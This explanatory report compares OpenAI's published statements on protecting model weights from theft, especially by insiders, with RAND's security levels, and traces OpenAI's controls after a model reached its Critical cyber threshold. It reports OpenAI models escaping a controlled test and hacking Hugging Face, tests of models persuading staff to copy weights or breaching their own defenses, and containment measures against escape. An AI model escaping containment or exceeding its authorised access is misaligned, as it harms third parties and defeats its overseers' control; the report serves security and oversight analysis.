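# OpenAI's published security claims compared with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and RAND's security levels

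## Model weights, insiders and RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in files, which a server loads to compute answers to users' questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published statements about how they protect these files from theft, including theft by their own employees. These statements are hard to compare without a common measure. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), comes closest to providing one. It proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

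Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations that use the weights, but RAND considered that harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

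Most of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, such as the filters that block dangerous requests, the records of who asked what, and the ability to suspend accounts. They do not apply to a copy of the weights held by someone else. The model's trained tendency to refuse some requests remains in the copy, but whoever holds it can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer also cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

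The size of model weights helps defenders. Frontier models run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize or dictate the weights, and moving them out unnoticed is difficult. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, calls weights uniquely defensible for this reason.

### Why insiders are a separate problem

An outside hacker has to get into the company's systems, reach the machines that hold the weights and then copy out a very large file undetected. An insider, meaning an employee, a contractor or a partner's employee with some legitimate access, is already in the company's systems and may already be able to reach those machines. Firewalls and login checks are designed to keep out strangers, so they let insiders through.

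RAND attributed a large portion of insider risk to mistakes and careless habits. A hacker who steals an employee's login also looks like that employee to the system. For deliberate cases, RAND drew on the history of espionage. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Her recruiters chose her for her views on US policy in Central America. Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. RAND classed his case as "candidate placement", in which an intelligence service prepares someone to win a sensitive job.

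A recruiter can lie about who is asking. RAND described how an adversary can also fit the story to the employee, for example by telling a researcher who thinks AI progress should be slower about a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. RAND cited a US Department of Defense report which found that people had seen worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of convicted employee exfiltration cases. As far as the report could tell, nobody had noticed such behavior in the remaining cases.

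Security teams have a standard set of tools against this, and the same terms turn up throughout the companies' policies:

- Least privilege gives each person only the access that the job requires. A recruiter in human resources cannot open the weight files, and neither can most engineers.
- Multi-party approval stops anyone from acting alone. An engineer who wants to change the code that guards the weights needs a second person to agree. Anthropic calls this two-party control.
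- Time-limited access makes permissions lapse. A researcher who gets access for a one-week experiment has to ask again the week after.
- Egress controls limit the data that can leave a secure environment, either by destination (an allowlist) or by rate (a bandwidth cap). At a cap of one gigabyte a month, a researcher would need about 83 years to carry out a one-terabyte model.
- Logging keeps a record of who did what. If someone copies a file at three in the morning, investigators can find out whose account did it.
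- Red-teaming means paying skilled people to attack the system. A company might hand outside testers an ordinary employee's login and ask them to get the weights out.

None of these measures does much alone. A log records a theft without preventing it. A two-person rule is worth little if the software lets one person override it, a weakness RAND warned about. RAND described a heated debate among its experts over rate caps. Some thought them an excellent tool that honest researchers would barely notice, while others thought them both useless and a serious obstacle to work. A thief can also make do with a compressed copy, so RAND advised planning as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than the files. That cuts the 83 years to about eight for one account, and less if several people pool their allowances.

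### Five classes of attacker

RAND's team based its security levels on the ways attackers could steal model weights. It searched the literature and interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials, and identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The team included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

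The list includes everyday methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, phishing and guessing passwords. It also includes reading secrets from a machine's electrical emanations, compromising a supplier, querying a model so heavily that the attacker can reconstruct it, and sending soldiers to seize a data center. Five of the 38 vectors concern people, from bribery and extortion to planted job candidates. The experts then scored the feasibility of each vector from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. Each score is for a single operation against an average tech company with ordinary security, so many attempts would raise the odds beyond what the scores suggest.

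In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report, reprinted the definitions of the five classes unchanged:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Level set against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
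| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has access instead | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers such as legal cover | SL4 |
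| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

These are rough upper limits on a continuum, and RAND's definitions take precedence over the labels. The budget covers only the specific operation. A state that has already paid for its hackers, its stock of unpublished software flaws and its network of agents can use them on top of that budget, so it can do much more with $10 million at OC4 than a newcomer could.

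The steps between classes are also uneven, with the budget growing a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It scored eight of the 38 attack vectors as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and its own disgruntled staff has little reason to defend against those eight, which a foreign intelligence service can still use.

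Each security level has the same number as the class of attacker it is meant to stop. SL1 should stop hobbyists and hackers who attack at random. SL2 should stop most individual professionals, and capable groups when they are not trying hard. SL3 covers well-known criminal gangs, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most routine operations by state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies. SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states prioritize above all others. RAND uses weaker wording for SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

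### What it takes to meet a level

A security level is therefore a claim about which attackers would fail. RAND also attached a list of measures to each level, which it calls a benchmark, but warned against treating the benchmark as the level itself. It wrote that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that security teams should use them to inform their decisions, not to replace them.

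The RAND team placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks, then adjusted the lists over several rounds with experts. Each benchmark is therefore an estimate of the minimum needed, and the experts agreed less as the levels rose. They mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, while at SL3 some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a company could implement every SL5 measure and still not reach SL5.

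RAND stressed that spending more on defending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company can guard its main store of weights very well and still have them stolen from a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

The benchmarks are therefore better at showing that a company falls short of a level than that it meets one. If a company consistently lacks the measures on the SL3 list and has nothing equivalent, that is decent evidence that it is below SL3. But having all of them doesn't show that it could stop a syndicate or an insider. Only testing and a record of withstanding attacks can provide some evidence of that.

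RAND does not certify companies against its security levels. Its SL3 benchmark borrows measures from a US defense certification program that includes formal assessments, but RAND stated that this did not imply a compliance process. A company's claim to be at SL3 is therefore its own judgment or a consultant's.

Others have begun to turn the levels into standards an auditor could use. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest level, in May 2026. Two months later, the agenda for a workshop on AI data center security at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included a talk by a RAND researcher titled "RAND SL3 Standard". A written standard would at least define what a company commits to when it claims SL3, but someone outside the company would still have to check the claim.

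### Where insiders enter the scale

RAND's SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND noted that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds them, in the same class as outside criminal groups. A criminal group has money and skill but no access, while a senior researcher may have access and little else. RAND grouped them despite this difference because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The measures for each only partly overlap, and the SL3 benchmark combines both sets. They overlap partly because controls on insiders also stop outsiders who have stolen an insider's identity.

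RAND's experts also disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that tighter software interfaces, which let people use the weights without being able to copy them, would ease much of the disagreement.

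SL3 does not cover every insider threat, though. The insider in the OC3 definition has few resources beyond the access itself. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited, trained or threatened has the staff and money of an OC4 or OC5 operation behind them. RAND's definitions of those classes list human intelligence among the attackers' professions. On that reading, insiders are a problem from SL3 to the top of the scale, and a claim of protection against insiders means little unless the company making it specifies which insiders and who might be helping them.

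### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Its team did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice. Meeting the whole benchmark would probably take help from the national security community, and doing so while keeping a model available to customers would take new hardware.

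RAND has since revised part of that answer. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design relies on strict partitioning, devices that physically let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND now holds that such centers "can be implemented today using proven technologies". Because they have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin. The design does not cover the places where a developer trains models and where its researchers work with the weights every day, which is where most of its insiders are.

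Others are less optimistic. The task force described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* started from the judgment that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5. It thought that, unless something changed, companies would probably not reach that level before AI systems could automate AI research. Thiergart (2025), one of the task force's two leads, said in the talk *Security* that it aimed to make SL5 an available option for US labs within three years. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, called for government involvement and proposed a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

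### Algorithmic secrets

In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework beyond weights to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a thief with enough computing power and engineers can apply a stolen training method to every model they build afterwards.

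Such secrets are too small for their size to protect them. They are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some could be shared in a short conversation. RAND counted 44 attack vectors for these secrets, 38 of them carried over from the 2024 list. The six new ones include former employees and casual questioning that draws a secret out of someone. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

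This second scale, ISL1 to ISL5, uses the same five classes of attacker and builds on the measures for weights. A company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales. In the report's example, a developer pursues level 4 for its weights and stays at level 2 for its insights. A claim to have reached a RAND level is therefore incomplete unless the company specifies whether it applies to weights or insights.

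## What OpenAI has said about who can reach its model weights

OpenAI has published more than a dozen statements about security since 2023, most of which mention its model weights. The most detailed is a June 2024 blog post about the system researchers used to request access. The most binding are two policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which give less detail about access than the post. In these statements, "requires" means a rule is already in force and "will require" means OpenAI has promised one, but "might require" and "may include" don't commit it to anything specific.

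### The first promises

In July 2023 OpenAI made voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House. In a progress report that October, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights. It said it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft, its technology partner. Everyone else used the models through an API, which passes a question to the model and returns the answer without giving the user the weights. OpenAI did not say which of its own or Microsoft's employees could access the weights.

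The first policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), followed in December. Under it, the company graded its models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It graded each model with and without its safeguards. The grade without safeguards determined how much security the weights needed, which makes sense because a thief can remove most of the safeguards.

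OpenAI promised that it "will ensure Security is appropriately tailored" to any model graded high or critical, to prevent exfiltration (copying the model out without permission). A later passage on asset protection required security to be "hardened" by the time a model reached the high grade. OpenAI defined this as having network and computing controls "designed to help prevent" theft, "as assessed and implemented by the Security team." The same team would therefore build the controls and judge whether they were good enough.

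OpenAI introduced the specific measures with the words "This might require" and did not commit to any of them. They included reducing access to "a limited nameset of people", a strict approval process, and running the model only in restricted environments. All of these would have meaningfully limited insiders.

OpenAI tied security to particular attackers in two worked examples. In the first, a model becomes highly persuasive, and the company must stop theft by "relevant actors", who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. In the second, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach critical risk for hacking and must guard against "all newly relevant actors". RAND similarly defined its levels by the attackers they should stop, but OpenAI did not estimate how much money, skill or inside help its attackers would have.

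The beta also contained a template of tests that OpenAI might run. One covered an insider threat, measuring whether a model could persuade any employee to try copying the weights to a new location. Another measured whether a model could break through the defenses around its own weights. The tests were only illustrations, with placeholders instead of numbers.

### Why the weights have to stay online

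OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) explains why weights are harder to protect than other valuable files. The owner of a large cryptocurrency holding can keep its keys on a device that never connects to the internet. OpenAI can't do that with its weights, because customers' questions have to reach the servers that hold them, and researchers need the weights on the machines where they train new models. Hackers can target any of those places, as well as the credentials of everyone who works there.

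OpenAI then proposed six measures for future infrastructure. One was hardware that keeps weights encrypted until they are inside the chip that uses them, so that anyone who broke into storage would get only scrambled data. Another was isolation from the cloud provider. Weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", or by an adversary who had stolen their credentials or bribed them. For data centers, OpenAI expected two-person rules and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. It also wanted to explore remote "kill switches" that could cut off a building or wipe its data.

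These were goals, and OpenAI wrote that reaching them at the necessary scale would take "research, investment, and commitment". It also wrote that early versions of the encrypted hardware were only just coming onto the market.

Later that month, OpenAI (2024) listed ten safety practices for a summit in Seoul. It said it restricted access to training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets "on a need-to-know basis". It also said it needed to improve its security to "ultimately be resilient to sophisticated state actor attacks". In RAND's terms, that would mean stopping at least some OC4 operations and perhaps OC5 ones.

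### One researcher's request

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a June 2024 post, is the closest OpenAI has come to describing who can reach its model weights. In it, OpenAI described its research supercomputers and the controls around them, and called the description a "current snapshot".

Suppose that an OpenAI researcher in mid-2024 wanted to run an experiment on a model that the company had not yet released. On OpenAI's account, the request would have gone roughly like this:

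1. The researcher connects over a private network and logs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The service assesses how risky the session looks and flags unusual logins, which might catch a hacker with a stolen password.
2. The researcher opens AccessManager, a service that OpenAI built to manage internal permissions, and searches for the storage that holds the model. GPT-4 suggests roles that would grant access. The aim is to steer people toward narrow roles, since employees who can't find the right one tend to ask for something too broad. A human checks the suggestion.
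3. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the policy for that storage. Policies can be strict or flexible depending on what they protect. For storage that contains model weights, getting access "requires multi-party approval".
4. The researcher receives a permission with an end date. If nobody renews it, the account loses the extra access.
5. The storage sits on a private link, away from the open internet. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, checks the researcher's identity and permission before it opens the files.
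6. The experiment runs under Kubernetes, software that manages jobs across many machines. Its policies limit what the job can do and which parts of the network it can reach. OpenAI puts some higher-risk jobs inside gVisor, which adds a further barrier between the job and the machine.
7. If the researcher's code tries to send the weights to an outside server, the network blocks the transfer unless the server is on OpenAI's list of approved destinations.
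8. Monitoring systems watch for anything the other controls miss. OpenAI wrote that "Details of these controls are intentionally withheld."

Similarly, an engineer needed approval from more than one person to merge infrastructure code into the branch that OpenAI deploys from. This keeps a single engineer from bypassing AccessManager by altering the software that enforces it.

These controls would make it hard for a researcher to take a model on impulse. They also protect against outsiders. OpenAI wrote that the approval and expiry rules reduce the risk from compromised employee accounts as well as from the employees themselves.

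OpenAI did not say how many people must approve a request, whether they can be close colleagues of the person asking, or how long a permission lasts. If two members of the same small team can approve each other's requests for six months at a time, the rule is much weaker than if a security officer has to agree every week. OpenAI also did not say how many people had access at any one time, the question that divided RAND's experts.

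The approval rule also applies to getting access, not to each use of it. Nothing in the post suggests that a researcher with active permission needs a second person to copy a file. After that, protection depends on the network rules and the monitoring. The network rules limit where data can go, but OpenAI did not mention a cap on how much can leave, so someone could use an approved destination that accepts uploads to take the weights out.

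OpenAI also hedged twice in the post. Under the heading "Flexibility", it wrote that in some cases "it is vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls", without saying who grants them or how often. It also introduced its summary of the measures that protect weights with the words "These measures may include", although the summary repeats the approval rule that OpenAI had stated without qualification a few paragraphs earlier. The most charitable reading is that "may" is legal caution about a summary, but the word could make it harder to hold OpenAI to the post.

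OpenAI reported that "a leading third-party security consultancy" had run a penetration test, an authorized attack meant to find weaknesses, on the research environment. It did not name the firm or publish any findings. OpenAI was also "exploring compliance regimes" for the environment because it thought no existing standard quite fit the problem of protecting weights.

### More investment and more testing

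In September 2024 a committee of OpenAI's board finished a 90-day review of safety and security. In response, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it was "pursuing expanded internal information segmentation" and hiring more staff for its round-the-clock security teams. Segmentation is much the same as the compartmentalization RAND recommends, and it matters for algorithmic secrets as well as weights. OpenAI did not say which information it would segment or by when.

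The following February, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported "significant investments" in protection against insiders and referred readers to the June 2024 post for the architecture. For training environments and algorithmic secrets, OpenAI described "strict access controls" where it had written "need-to-know" nine months earlier. The change may mean nothing, but "strict" is a matter of opinion, whereas someone could check a need-to-know rule against a list of who has access.

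OpenAI was more specific about testing in March, when *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reported that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments. OpenAI also raised its largest reward for outsiders who report security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, and said that attackers had recently sent its employees targeted phishing emails. Naming the testing firm is an improvement on "a leading consultancy", because SpecterOps has a reputation to lose. But OpenAI did not publish the results or say whether the testers started with an ordinary employee's access, which a test of insider threats would need.

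### What OpenAI requires for High models

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, keeps two grades, High and Critical, and tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of them must have security controls during development that meet a "High standard", which OpenAI set out in an appendix. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models and committed to halting their development until it had one.

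Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it would help the company's researchers about as much as a capable mid-career engineer. Security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI listed for that rating, so protection there depends heavily on preventing theft of the model.

The appendix introduces its list of controls with "We will require the following practices for High capability models", which is firmer than the beta's "might require". The list is also longer. It includes threat models covering internal and external adversaries, layered defenses, least privilege, logging, staff on call day and night, red-teaming, and checks on suppliers. Employees must use multi-factor authentication and company-managed devices, and outside auditors must regularly validate the controls. OpenAI also promised to summarize "security findings, remediation efforts, and key metrics"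 for the public. This is one of the most useful commitments in these documents because outsiders could check whether the summaries appear.

OpenAI was less firm about who can reach the weights. It wrote that access to all models, and High models especially, "must be strictly limited" and protected by strong authentication, and "may require additional approvals". The last phrase would allow one person to reach a High model with one manager's agreement, or with no approval beyond the original grant. A few lines later, OpenAI wrote that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". The appendix is therefore clearer about involving a second person in changes to the systems around the weights than in access to the weights themselves.

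It is also hard to tell how binding the list is. The main text refers to the appendix as the standard that High models must meet, and OpenAI introduced the list of security controls with "We will require". But the appendix is titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", and OpenAI warned at the top that readers should not take its safeguards as "a definitive or comprehensive list". Perhaps OpenAI meant the warning only for the earlier sections on misuse and misaligned models, but it didn't say so.

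The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews OpenAI's safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a designee can accept or reject. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it announced the change and still did more than the competitor. OpenAI did not specify whether this applies to the security of weights. In August 2026, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

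### Assurances to governments and customers

In May 2025 OpenAI was preparing to build data centers with foreign governments through a program named OpenAI for Countries. The plan raised concern in Washington about who would be near the weights. In a paper on security for the program, OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models, and wrote, "No individual or entity will gain such access without our direct approval."

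OpenAI's promise to require "direct approval" is the plainest sentence in any of the documents and isn't qualified by "may", but it doesn't specify how many people must approve access. In 2023, OpenAI said that only it and Microsoft held the weights of its most powerful models. The approval rule allows as many partners as OpenAI chooses to approve. That may be unavoidable with data centers in several countries, but it makes the quality of each approval matter more.

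OpenAI treated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. In the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, OpenAI said it protected the weights with "a combination of access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring". It also said it had "purpose-built detections and controls" against theft of high-risk weights and a dedicated insider-risk program.

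The card's security section is two short paragraphs with no numbers. Elsewhere, OpenAI reported that 19 biology specialists spent about 380 hours trying to get dangerous answers out of the model. They submitted 46 possible ways around the safeguards, three of which yielded information that OpenAI thought useful for making a weapon. Readers can use these figures to judge roughly how hard the model was to misuse, but the card gives no similar figures for judging how hard it was to steal.

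OpenAI's partial explanation was that it expected people who wanted to cause severe harm with the model to do so mainly by questioning it persistently, so it concentrated on that. The remaining risks it discussed did not include theft. Concentrating on questioning seems reasonable for a lone extremist, but less convincing for an intelligence service, which may have no interest in the chat window if it can get the weights.

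In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* repeated the system card's four items in almost the same words, along with the insider-risk program. It presented them as the foundation of OpenAI's defenses against misuse of its models for hacking and did not mention weights. TechInformed reported that a cyber defense plan from April 2026 had frontier model security as one of its five pillars.

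### The document for regulators

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, its last description of its controls before the events of that summer. OpenAI (2026) introduced it as an account of how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained in force as the company's own policy, so the new document is a summary for regulators. OpenAI committed to reassessing it at least once a year and to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

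The section on security has four parts:

- **Weights.** OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls. It gave multi-party approval as an example of those controls, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. Access controls and inspections also protect the buildings.
- **Interfaces.** Only authorized personnel can use a model's parameters (another word for its weights) through software interfaces, and OpenAI limits the rate of access. It monitors use, and the granting of access "may be monitored and logged".
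- **Insiders.** OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity on its internal systems. Models run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment, "with restricted egress by default".
- **Assurance.** OpenAI tests its controls through red-teaming, penetration tests and vulnerability scans, and holds an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audit reports, which concern general information security.

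OpenAI called this a "non-exhaustive list", so it may do more.

"Unreleased" could refer to models that OpenAI hasn't launched, or to any weights that it hasn't published, including those of GPT-5, which millions of people use. On the first reading, the strongest protections would cover a model only until its launch, after which its weights are copied to many more servers and their theft would do just as much damage. The June 2024 post had a similar limit, since it described research systems and not the servers that answer customers. The GPT-5 system card suggests that OpenAI also protects the weights of launched models, but OpenAI has never described that protection in comparable detail.

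### Where the wording became firmer or looser

OpenAI's statements about approval have moved back and forth:

| Document | Date | OpenAI's words on approval for access |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | High-risk models "might require" a "strict approval process" |
| Post on research infrastructure | June 2024 | Access to storage with weights "requires multi-party approval" |
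| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Access "may require additional approvals" |
| OpenAI for Countries paper | May 2025 | No access "without our direct approval" |
| GPT-5 system card | August 2025 | "access control", with no mention of approval |
| Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Access controls, "e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging" |

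OpenAI's June 2024 wording is its firmest on how many people must approve access to weights, and OpenAI has not repeated it in a policy. By May 2026 OpenAI was mentioning multi-party approval again, but only as an example. The Frontier Governance Framework alone doesn't make clear whether every request for weights needs a second person's approval or only some do.

Other commitments also became vaguer. OpenAI's 2024 post described permissions that expire automatically, but in both later policies the company promised regular access reviews instead. Reviews can also catch outdated access, but only if someone does them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that access "must be logged and reviewed". A year later, it said only that it "may" log the granting of access through interfaces, a record investigators would want after a theft. OpenAI's May 2024 aim of withstanding sophisticated state attackers does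 not reappear in the security section of either policy.

Some of the wording became firmer. The 2026 framework includes rate limits on access through interfaces, which the 2024 post lacked, and screening of staff and contractors, which was not in earlier documents. OpenAI did not describe what the screening involves. The 2025 requirement for outside audits of the controls around High models went well beyond the beta, under which the security team would have assessed its own work.

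None of this shows that OpenAI changed its practices. The documents had different purposes. A policy sets a minimum that a company has to meet for years, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "may". A blog post describes a system on a particular day, partly to attract job applicants, as the June 2024 post openly did. AccessManager may well still be running with every rule intact. But if the policy is the minimum, outsiders can hold OpenAI only to that, and it does not clearly require a second approver.

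### OpenAI's case for saying less

OpenAI's best defense of its record starts with layered security. The company wrote in May 2024 that "There are no flawless systems", and that good design assumes individual controls will fail. By that reasoning, nobody should judge OpenAI on a single rule, because a thief has to beat all of them. If four independent controls each stopped 80 percent of attempts, fewer than two in a thousand would succeed.

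This argument works well for hackers but is weaker for insiders, because some of the layers check that someone is an authorized employee. A researcher who already has permission has passed the login and the approval, so only two of the four controls are left, and by the same arithmetic 40 attempts in a thousand would succeed. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a long list of controls can overstate protection against staff.

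OpenAI has also said that its practices align with ISO 27001, SOC 2 and two US government programs. In 2023 it mentioned a portal where customers and others can review its audit reports. The scope of those audits is a separate question, but they are a legitimate way to give the public some assurance beyond OpenAI's word without publishing the details.

Another reason to withhold security details is that attackers can read them too. OpenAI has never set out this argument at length. It gave no reason in 2024 for withholding its detection controls, and in the 2025 framework it said only that it might redact disclosures "to protect intellectual property or safety". The reason is fairly obvious for detection controls, since an employee who knows that copying 50 gigabytes in an hour triggers an alarm can copy 40 instead.

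That reasoning doesn't justify everything OpenAI has left out. In June 2024 it published the name of its access system, its approval rule and its policy of blocking outgoing traffic by default, evidently because it thought attackers would gain little from knowing them. The missing details about approval are mostly similar. A list of the people who can approve access would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe. But from a rule requiring two approvers, one of them from outside the team, and limiting permission to a week, a thief would mostly learn that stealing the weights is difficult.

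## What OpenAI added when a model reached its Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework listed security controls for High models but not for Critical ones. A model that had reached the Critical threshold, or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, would need extra safety and security controls during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified controls that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model.

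OpenAI said the new controls would need to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external", as well as misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It had therefore recognized insider threats before it had a Critical model. One critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities.

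### Four weeks from warning to release

Nearly 16 months later, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

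OpenAI was already dealing with a July incident in which some of its models escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Astra was not involved. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security issue, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later attributed the intrusion to misaligned behavior by the models. That diagnosis largely explains why most of the new controls are meant to contain a model.

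On August 18 OpenAI described those controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In one test of its ability to exploit known flaws, the model had found and used two unknown ones. In another test, it had built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release.

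### Whether OpenAI kept the 2025 promise

OpenAI added security controls during development, which delayed some of its own work. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and on August 18 a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI did not halt Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, and work that met the new requirements continued. Whether this broke the 2025 rule depends on whether OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard by then. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so an internal document might be enough. But on August 18 OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks since the incident, so it may have been writing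 the standard while some of the work continued.

OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by December 2026. It promised on August 18 to "evolve" the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the next day that a new version was in preparation. When OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, its post still linked to the April 2025 version. On September 28, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. No revised version appears among the items dated October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, and the November 18 overview describes safeguards but does not replace the policy.

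OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework alongside the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, so the newer framework doesn't count as the missing update.

OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but outsiders had no published Critical security standard to check this claim against. Pausing costly training runs arguably mattered more than revising a document, and if the company had to choose between them in August, it probably chose correctly.

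### Controls that contain the model

OpenAI's most detailed measures apply to workloads, the jobs that run on its research computers. Jobs that execute model-written or other untrusted code now have to run in stronger sandboxes, which should contain any damage the code does.

OpenAI also added network isolation, designed so that breaking into one job, or one service that supports it, would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* went further, describing offline environments for training and testing and reporting that OpenAI used its strongest models to search for ways out of them. OpenAI automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November overview.

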